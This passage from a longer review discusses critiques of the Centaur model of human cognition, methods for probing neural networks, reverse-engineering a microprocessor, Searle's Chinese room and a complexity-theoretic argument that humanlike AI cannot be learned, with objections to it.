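Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that these tests were not severe. They tried Centaur on tasks where people have well-known limits. People can commonly repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat 256, according to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprinted *Science* news story. University of Edinburgh lecture slides give the figure as 64 and add that Centaur recalled a list either perfectly or not at all. Bowers and his colleagues also got it to give response times of one millisecond, far too fast for a person to see a signal and press a key.

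Both results follow from the way Centaur works. It can copy the digits because they stay in its input, whereas a person has to remember them after they disappear. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that a response time is just more text for Centaur to predict.

If Centaur is only a tool for prediction, it is reasonable not to expect it to work so far outside the conditions of its training. But a theory of short-term memory should explain why people can recall only about seven digits. Centaur has nothing that would produce this limit, even though it predicted people's responses to lists of ordinary length better than a specialised model did.

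### Predicting a player and being one

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur by having it play a whole game by itself, so that the record contained its own earlier choices instead of a person's. Good prediction doesn't guarantee good play. Suppose a person picks machine 1 for 53 turns and then machine 2 for 47, because machine 1 stopped paying well after turn 50. A program that always predicts a repeat is right on 98 of the 99 turns after the first, but if it plays alone, it never changes machine.

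They used a game of this kind, in which machine 1 pays 80 per cent of the time and machine 2 pays 20 per cent, until the odds swap after turn 50. For comparison, they simulated players who follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of learning from rewards. Such a player keeps an estimate *V* of each machine's value and corrects it after each payout *r*:

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

With *α* at 0.5, an estimate of 0.8 drops to 0.4 after one turn without a payout and to 0.2 after two, so the player soon tends to switch. Centaur predicted these players' choices better than Llama did. But when the two models played alone, Centaur switched less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched.

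Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, which they considered a much stronger test than prediction. In one slot-machine game, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points to their 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at the same game turn by turn and found that Centaur did not explore more when it had six turns left than when it had one. People do, because they can still use what they learn. Unlike people's choices, Centaur's also did not improve over the six turns.

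Centaur did worst on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. Players have to work out a hidden rule, such as matching cards by colour, and find a new one when the feedback changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

### Which information the models use

Centaur may also be predicting choices from earlier choices and largely ignoring the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task from the text and found that Centaur still outperformed specialised models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with a command to output the letter J every time. Centaur's predictions would have been useless if it had followed this instruction, but it still beat the specialised models on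 all four tasks they tried, though it did worse than with the original text.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, because it did not follow an instruction to press J every time. Their test is less clear than it looks, because Centaur is designed to predict participants' choices, and the participants in the record were not pressing J every time. A sensible person guessing the next entry might ignore the instruction too. Liu and Ding had also picked the four tasks on which Centaur had done best.

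Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test with eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. In 27 experiments, they removed more and more of the text and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance remained:

| Text the model received | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
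| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of details | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −26% |

On average, then, earlier choices alone were not enough for accurate prediction, and the models relied heavily on what participants had seen and what feedback they had received. But the negative figures suggest that the test exaggerates this reliance. Losing information should not make a model do worse than chance. These models did, so they must have given high probability to wrong choices, perhaps because the altered text was unlike anything in their training. Training new models on the altered text would give a fairer measure.

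### Behaviour without cognition

Orr and colleagues believe that Centaur would explain little even if it passed all these tests. They think it is on the way to becoming a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanism. They contrast it with *cognitive architectures* such as ACT-R and Soar, programs that use one set of mental mechanisms for many tasks. These mechanisms rule out some kinds of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of this kind would allow memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. But if researchers trained Llama on records from imaginary people with such memories, it would probably learn to predict their behaviour as well as it predicts that of real people.

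Researchers can learn little from Centaur's failures. If ACT-R predicted the wrong rate of forgetting, a researcher would examine its theory of memory, but when Centaur fails to switch slot machines, the cause could be the training data, the training method or any of 70 billion weights. Orr and colleagues' point is better put this way than in their conclusion that Centaur "isn't even wrong", which is too strong because the finished model makes definite predictions, some of them false.

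Binz and colleagues did have one result about Centaur's internal workings. Its internal vectors predicted the brain activity of 94 people playing the treasure game better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues reply that the brain and the network both have to register what happens in the game, so one will help predict the other even if they process it differently. Binz and colleagues also had to fit a separate formula for each region of each person's brain.

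Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, strengthened this objection by testing other models on the same game. In some comparisons, language models given a description of the game but not trained on people's choices in it predicted those choices about as well as Centaur. Models without this training could also match brain activity closely. Centaur's success on this game is therefore weak evidence that its training gave it a humanlike process.

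Binz conceded part of the criticism when he told Zimmer (2025), in the *New York Times*, that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory, "at least not out of the box". He said he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. Live Science asked the team about a later critical study but had received no response by publication.

### A yardstick for simpler theories

A benchmark can be useful even if nobody understands how it works. People's choices are partly random, so when a simple theory gets some of them wrong, a psychologist can't tell whether those choices were unpredictable or the theory is missing something. If Centaur reliably predicts them, the theory is missing something. *Scientific regret minimisation* is the practice of looking for such cases and using them to improve the theory.

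Binz and colleagues tried it on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product good or bad. Given the records, DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people chose the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. This rule fitted people's choices better than the three theories in the original study, but Centaur fitted them better still, scoring 72.5 to the rule's 181.7 on a measure where lower is better.

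The researchers then examined choices that Centaur had predicted but the rule had not. In these cases, people had chosen the product that had fewer good ratings but was liked by a more reliable expert. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting good ratings and trusting the best expert. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and is easy to understand.

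For example, suppose only the best of four experts likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. Counting favours B by 2 to 1. Weighting the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst, favours A by 1 to 0.375. A mix of 30 per cent counting and 70 per cent weighting favours A by 1 to 0.86. But if the two experts who like B are the second- and third-best, the same mix favours B by 1.13 to 1. A psychologist can test such predictions on new participants.

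Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb rather than add up weighted ratings. The fit doesn't establish this, because in the example, combining the two rules gives exactly the same result as adding up ratings with weights of 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875. The weighted sum in the original study may have failed only because its weights, which ran from 0.9 down to 0.6, were too similar. Centaur helped the researchers find a better description of people's choices, but they would need other evidence, such as the order in which people look at the ratings, to learn how people make those choices.

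The yardstick doesn't have to be as large as Centaur. Orr and colleagues had wondered whether a model with 500 million weights might be enough. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. When they allowed training to make larger corrections, a model with 600 million weights matched Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. In one family of models, going from 600 million to 14 billion weights improved the score by only 0.02, whereas training on Psych-101 improved scores by an average of 0.19. Size mattered much more in 18 new experiments, where only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that hadn't been trained on Psych-101.

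Oh and Gobet therefore recommend small models for estimating the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach, but only in experiments like those in the training data. A model's score shows only that people are at least that predictable. The models' similar scores suggest that there is little left to predict, but they all learned in the same way and may all have missed the same patterns. Training on a wider range of experiments could make the estimates more useful. The Decoder describes Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses.

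### Opening the model

Improving a theory in this way requires only Centaur's predictions. To treat Centaur itself as an explanation of the mind, researchers would have to know how it makes those predictions. Otherwise, Serre and Pavlick (2025) warn in *From Prediction to Understanding*, researchers replace one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity. Serre and Pavlick describe networks that learned to predict the orbits of simulated planets very accurately but failed on related physics tasks. The networks had apparently not learned Newton's laws, even though those laws had generated all their training data.

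Serre and Pavlick propose studying how the model works internally. Suppose a researcher finds a number inside Centaur that rises when the first slot machine pays and falls when it doesn't. The number may be an estimate of the machine's value, or it may have no effect on Centaur's choices. If she raises the number and Centaur then chooses the first machine more often, the number does affect its choices. She can then examine how the number changes. It might always move halfway towards the latest payout, or it might move less and less as experience accumulates. These two patterns lead to different choices after a long run of wins ends, so she can test which one people follow. Binz and colleagues mention studies of Centaur's internal workings as a next step.

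Work on other language models has already suggested a hypothesis about people. When a model processes the word "good", researchers can add a particular vector to its internal state to make it produce "bad", or a different vector to make it produce the Spanish "bueno". The same vectors work in other contexts. Serre and Pavlick suggest that human knowledge of meaning may be organised in a similar way. If so, relations between words should correspond to simple arithmetic on patterns of brain activity, which researchers could look for with brain scans or electrical recordings.

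To test this, researchers have to decide what the arithmetic is. The simplest idea is that adding a fixed vector *v* to the pattern for any word gives the pattern for its opposite:

good + *v* = bad

bad + *v* = good

Together, these equations imply that 2*v* = 0, so *v* would be zero and "good" and "bad" would have the same pattern. The vector therefore can't represent a fixed step from a word to its opposite. It more likely works as an instruction to find the opposite, which the rest of the network carries out.

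The corresponding prediction for people is that looking for a word's opposite changes brain activity in a similar way whatever the word. To test this, researchers could record people's brain activity while they read "hot" and again while they think of its opposite, do the same with twenty other words, and average the differences. Adding this average to the activity pattern for reading a new word should predict the pattern that appears when someone looks for that word's opposite. An average from a translation task should predict it less well.

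Serre and Pavlick propose the hypothesis but don't test it. A positive result would support it only modestly, because people might prepare for any task in a consistent way even if their knowledge of words had a quite different structure.

### Testing the tools on a microprocessor

Conclusions about a network's internal workings are only as good as the tools used to study them. Those tools can be tested on a machine that engineers already understand. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested methods from neuroscience this way, on a simulation of an early microprocessor, the MOS 6502. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) describes the study. The chip's three "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording wanted to recover the kind of description an engineer would give, with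 a memory and an arithmetic unit built from simple adders.

The methods, which included lesions, tuning and correlations, did not recover this design. Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods may fail to give meaningful understanding of nervous systems "regardless of the amount of data". Simple examples show how each method can mislead.

In a lesion study, a researcher disables one part of a system and sees what stops working. Suppose a chip runs three video games, and one of its transistors carries a 1 to the next column in binary addition. If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs this particular carry, disabling the transistor will crash Donkey Kong but not the other two games, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the transistor is specifically for Donkey Kong.

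In a tuning study, a researcher looks for whatever makes a part most active. If a game stores the brightness of each point on the screen as a number from 0 to 15, the transistor that holds the first binary digit is on for every number from 8 to 15. That transistor looks like a detector of bright points, but a moment later it may hold part of the player's score. Correlations can also mislead. Two transistors may always switch together because both follow the chip's clock, even if neither affects the other.

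Each of these findings would be accurate, but none would show what the part does. Every game uses the same parts, and their contribution depends on how they are connected. Testing thousands of programs instead of three games would help, because the researcher could then notice that the first transistor matters only when a sum needs that carry.

How much this should worry neuroscientists depends on how similar a chip is to a brain. A chip follows a central clock, runs whatever program someone loads, and can stop working if one transistor breaks. A brain has many kinds of cells and can lose some of them with little effect. Its regions are also partly specialised, so damage to the visual areas can cause blindness but leave speech intact. Lesion and tuning studies may therefore reveal more about a brain than about a chip. Even so, researchers need to see the tools succeed on a system whose design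 they know before they can trust them.

Gurushankar and Grover propose a strict test of whether someone has reverse engineered a circuit. The person must be able to work out, from a short summary of the circuit, the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a specified new way, without trying every possible change. They prove that no general procedure can do this for every circuit, but show how to do it for some simple ones.

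By this criterion, training Centaur is not evidence that its builders understand it. They changed Llama's behaviour by adding about 100 million weights and having an automatic procedure adjust them. Someone who understood how Centaur plays the slot machines might be able to change just a few weights so that it switched reliably when the odds swapped.

Researchers could also test the tools for examining the inside of networks on the simulated slot-machine players, whose learning rule is known. They could train a small network on these players' choices and give it to a colleague who doesn't know the rule. If her tools work, she might find two internal numbers, one for each machine, that move halfway towards each new payout from their machine. Changing one of these numbers should alter the network's choices by the amount the rule predicts. If she didn't find them, the tools might be at fault,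 or the network might have learned a different procedure that leads to the same choices. To tell which, the researchers could build a second network and set its weights by hand so that it follows the rule.

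## Arguments that minds cannot be reverse engineered

Researchers who train a neural network or build a robot with ears modeled on a cricket's assume that they can recreate an ability outside the body that has it. Some critics think this is impossible in principle. They argue that a brain doesn't divide into parts with separate jobs, that a simulated mind wouldn't think, just as a simulated storm wouldn't be wet, or that no feasible computation could find a program that behaves like a person.

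### Systems that do not come apart

Schierwagen, in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012), describes the usual method as analysis followed by synthesis. Researchers split an ability into simpler ones, match each to a physical part of the brain, and build a system from copies of the parts. This method suits what Herbert Simon called a *nearly decomposable* system, whose parts behave almost independently in the short run. In a block of flats, for instance, a flat's temperature over the next few minutes depends on its own heater, and the neighbours' heaters matter only over several hours.

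Schierwagen argues that brains are not like this, because their parts evolved together, one part may serve several functions, and one function may depend on many scattered parts. His main example is the cortical column, a small circuit that some neuroscientists thought was repeated throughout the cerebral cortex. Two large projects, Blue Brain and SyNAPSE, set out to simulate the brain on that basis. Later studies found that the columns are not uniform across species, and nobody could find the basic function each one was supposed to compute.

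This shows that the column was a poor choice of part, but there may be better ones. To rule them out, Schierwagen relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called a system *simple* if a computer could run every model of it, and *complex* if some of its models are not computable. Complex systems contain loops in which the parts depend on the whole. For example, a cell's enzymes speed up the reactions that produce its enzymes. According to Rosen, taking such a system apart breaks the loops and destroys its complexity. Schierwagen concludes that the brain is complex in this sense and that both analysis and synthesis therefore "must necessarily fail".

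Miłkowski replies that Schierwagen bases this sweeping conclusion on a few badly designed simulations and wrongly assumes that decomposition requires the whole to be the sum of its parts, as the weight of a heap of sand is the sum of the weights of its grains. In most mechanisms, the arrangement of the parts matters too. For example, a cricket's directional hearing depends on how its ears are connected, yet Webb's group copied the connection as well as the parts.

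Strong interactions also don't make a system uncomputable. Nobody can predict the number of foxes on an island without considering the rabbits, but a program can update both numbers week by week. Schierwagen admits that Simon's and Rosen's definitions are not directly related, yet he treats Simon's indivisible systems as Rosen's complex ones. His evidence about shared functions and scattered parts suggests at most that brains are hard to divide, not that they do anything a program couldn't do.

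His argument is a good reason for caution about mechanism claims. If a brain region serves five functions, a model of one of them may badly misdescribe the region. The argument has little force against sufficiency claims, because researchers can train a network on video from a child's camera without first working out what each part of a brain does.

### A simulated storm is not wet

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. He argued that a computer model of thinking need not think, just as a computer model of a storm does not make anyone wet. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The answers might be as good as a native speaker's, but Searle argued that the man would not understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program does nothing more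 than the man does.

Miłkowski agrees that a simulation of the weather lacks many features of rain. He thinks rebuilding works only for capacities that have *organizational invariance*, a term he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. A capacity is organizationally invariant if it depends only on a system's causal organization, meaning which of its states cause which others, so anything with the same organization has the capacity, whatever it is made of. Addition is organizationally invariant, unlike wetness, so a program with the right organization really adds. Likewise, the Logic Theorist's proofs were real proofs that a mathematician could have used.

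Many of the abilities researchers have modelled probably meet the condition. Predicting where a hidden toy will reappear, or working out which food truck a student prefers, means turning some information into other information. Sensing meets the condition only in part, because a program could calculate the direction a song came from using a recording, but it needs something like an ear to pick up the sound.

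Feelings are harder to classify. An infant's surprise may include a failed prediction, which a program can also have, and arousal, which may require a body. Understanding is the disputed case. Searle denied that it depends on organization alone, because he thought that even a program that copied a Chinese speaker's neurons one by one would not understand Chinese. Tests in this field can't settle the dispute, because both sides can expect the same behaviour.

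A simulation can still teach us about something without sharing its properties. Forecasters use computer simulations to predict rain, even though the simulations don't produce any. Munakata and colleagues' network showed how a gradually strengthening memory could explain why infants look longer at unexpected events involving hidden objects at a younger age than they reach for those objects, whether or not the network itself expected anything.

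Searle's objection therefore mostly limits what researchers can say about the model itself. It affects a sufficiency claim only if the capacity includes more than behaviour. A program that correctly answers questions about Sally has the capacity to answer them, but it may not understand that Sally is mistaken.

### A proof about learning from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They ask whether anyone could find a humanlike program by learning from examples of what people do. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

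She can draw examples from a distribution *D*. Each pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* ones and zeros, with something a person did in that situation. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ counts as humanlike in situation *s*. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction is the score for choosing at random, and *ε*(*n*) is the required improvement. Her method only has to find such a program with probability *δ*(*n*). Both *ε* and *δ* may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*.

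This is a very low bar. If two of eight possible behaviours are humanlike, choosing at random scores 25 per cent. For situations 100 digits long, a score of 26 per cent could be enough, and the method could fail 99 times out of 100. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the task is *intractable*, meaning that no method can do it in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

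Their proof is a *reduction*: it shows that a fast method for this task would also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, each example is a string of digits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of limited length predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. With a fast learning method, Dr Ingenia could proceed as follows:

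1. She treats the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and runs her method on them.
2. She tests the resulting program on new examples.
3. She repeats this many times and keeps the best program.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, she answers that none does.

Suppose a perfect program exists and her method succeeds once in 100 attempts. Then 500 attempts would produce at least one good program more than 99 per cent of the time. She could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

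The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance follows from a 2022 result by Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. A fast algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance would give a fast algorithm, possibly using random choices, for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theorem therefore assumes that some problems in NP have no such algorithm, written NP ⊄ BPP. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that this assumption is widely believed but unproved.

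### Whose behaviour the proof is about

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the distribution *D* changes meaning during the argument. At first it stands for human behaviour, but in the reduction, Dr Ingenia's method receives examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. The proof works only if her method must learn from *every* distribution that a computer can sample quickly. It shows that no fast method can do this, but a method needs to learn from only one distribution to copy people.

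Guerzhoy exposes the gap by replacing human behaviour with the labels of photographs in the ImageNet collection. The proof would then show that learning those labels is intractable, but a neural network learned them in 2012. The same argument would apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones, which is easy to learn.

Gold's theorem about language learning has a similar limit, since it concerns a malicious speaker and not a parent. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, and a learning method can use its regularities. People playing chess, for example, mostly follow the rules. Guerzhoy notes that some good model exists for any particular computable function, even though no method is best for all of them. He leaves open whether engineers can find a method that suits human behaviour.

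One possible repair relies on people's ability to follow complicated procedures. If someone scrambled messages with a code whose rule no one could learn from examples, human behaviour would include something unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and that learning may become easier if the data include the written steps. The repair also conflicts with the theorem's low bar, because a program could fail on every scrambled message and still beat chance on average by predicting ordinary behaviour.

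According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that *D* is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample it in polynomial time. This doesn't answer the objection, because many distributions unlike human behaviour also meet that condition. Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, although Guerzhoy lists his objection as a 2026 article in the journal that published their theorem.

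Guerzhoy (2026) adds that nature has already produced humans. If producing them is intractable, he argues, then either the usual assumptions about hard problems are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. But producing humans may be an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. That possibility weakens his reason for doubting the usual assumptions, but supports his objection to the theorem, because a proof about the hardest cases doesn't show that the human case is hard.

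Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard they set. Yet Centaur learned from examples and predicted new participants' choices much better than chance. The researchers could reply that psychology experiments are simple situations and that performance will collapse in more complex ones. Their theorem doesn't prove this, though it may be true.

The theorem does support the claim that no fast, all-purpose method can learn from every possible source of data. A successful learner must make assumptions that suit its subject. This is another reason for builders to report the assumptions they put into a model.

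### Intractable does not mean exponential

Van Rooij and colleagues also write, less formally, that scaling up will take an "astronomical" amount of resources and that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". The theorem doesn't establish exponential growth. This difference matters because of the *exponential time hypothesis*, which held that 3-SAT, a logic problem in NP, takes exponential time to solve. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month.

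The theorem is unaffected because it needs only the weaker assumption that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution, even for algorithms that make random choices. A running time can be shorter than exponential and still longer than polynomial. For example, a problem of size *n* might take 2^√*n* steps. At size 400, that is about a million steps, compared with about 10^120 for 2^*n*. At size 10,000, it is about 10^30 steps, which is still far too many to be practical.

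Even if learning to copy people were intractable in the theorem's sense, the resources needed might not grow exponentially, and useful cases might still be feasible. But a faster method for 3-SAT wouldn't necessarily make learning faster, because translating a learning problem into 3-SAT can make it much larger, which could cancel the gain.

### Theory without building

Beyond proving a theorem, van Rooij and colleagues reject what they call *makeism*, the belief that researchers can build cognition and that doing so is enough to explain it (some makeists think it is also necessary). They want cognitive scientists to use AI instead as a source of concepts, proofs and simulations, and they regard existing AI systems as "decoys" that distort our picture of the mind.

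One of their tools is to ask whether a brain could carry out the computation that a theory describes. Suppose a theory holds that people find the most coherent set of opinions by comparing every combination. With 60 yes-or-no opinions, there are 2^60 combinations, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 36 years, so the theory must change. It could assume instead that each opinion depends only on the next one in a chain. A person could then work along the chain and consider four combinations at each of 59 links, or 236 in all. The revised theory predicts that people should have more trouble when every opinion bears on every other.

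This is a good way to improve a theory before anyone builds anything, and it doesn't depend on the disputed theorem. It doesn't rule out building, either. Van Rooij and colleagues accept simulations that show whether a proposed mechanism could produce a phenomenon, and they agree that a program's failures can be informative. Schatz and colleagues' model, which lost a foreign contrast without learning vowels and consonants, seems to be the kind of demonstration they allow.

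Their description of existing systems as decoys is less well supported. Without a proof that applies to human behaviour, researchers have to test each system against a particular claim. Centaur's ability to repeat 256 digits is good evidence that it is a poor model of human memory. But van Rooij and colleagues also write that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike is "not testing it critically enough", which would mean that no test result could count against their view.

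*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes AI for a history of mistaking artifacts for theories of cognition. The criticism is fair when someone offers a trained network as an explanation without knowing how it works. But an artifact can refute a theory without being a theory itself. For example, neural networks that produced new sentence structures weakened the argument that only symbols could explain this ability, and accepting this didn't require believing that the networks were minds. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a researcher's blog post, likewise argues that psychologists can learn from current systems, including about the effects of large and varied experience.

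Proofs and working systems can also be used to correct each other. A proof can show, before anyone tries to build a system, that the proposed computation would take too long. In Guerzhoy's objection, a network that had learned to label photographs helped to reveal what was missing from a proof.
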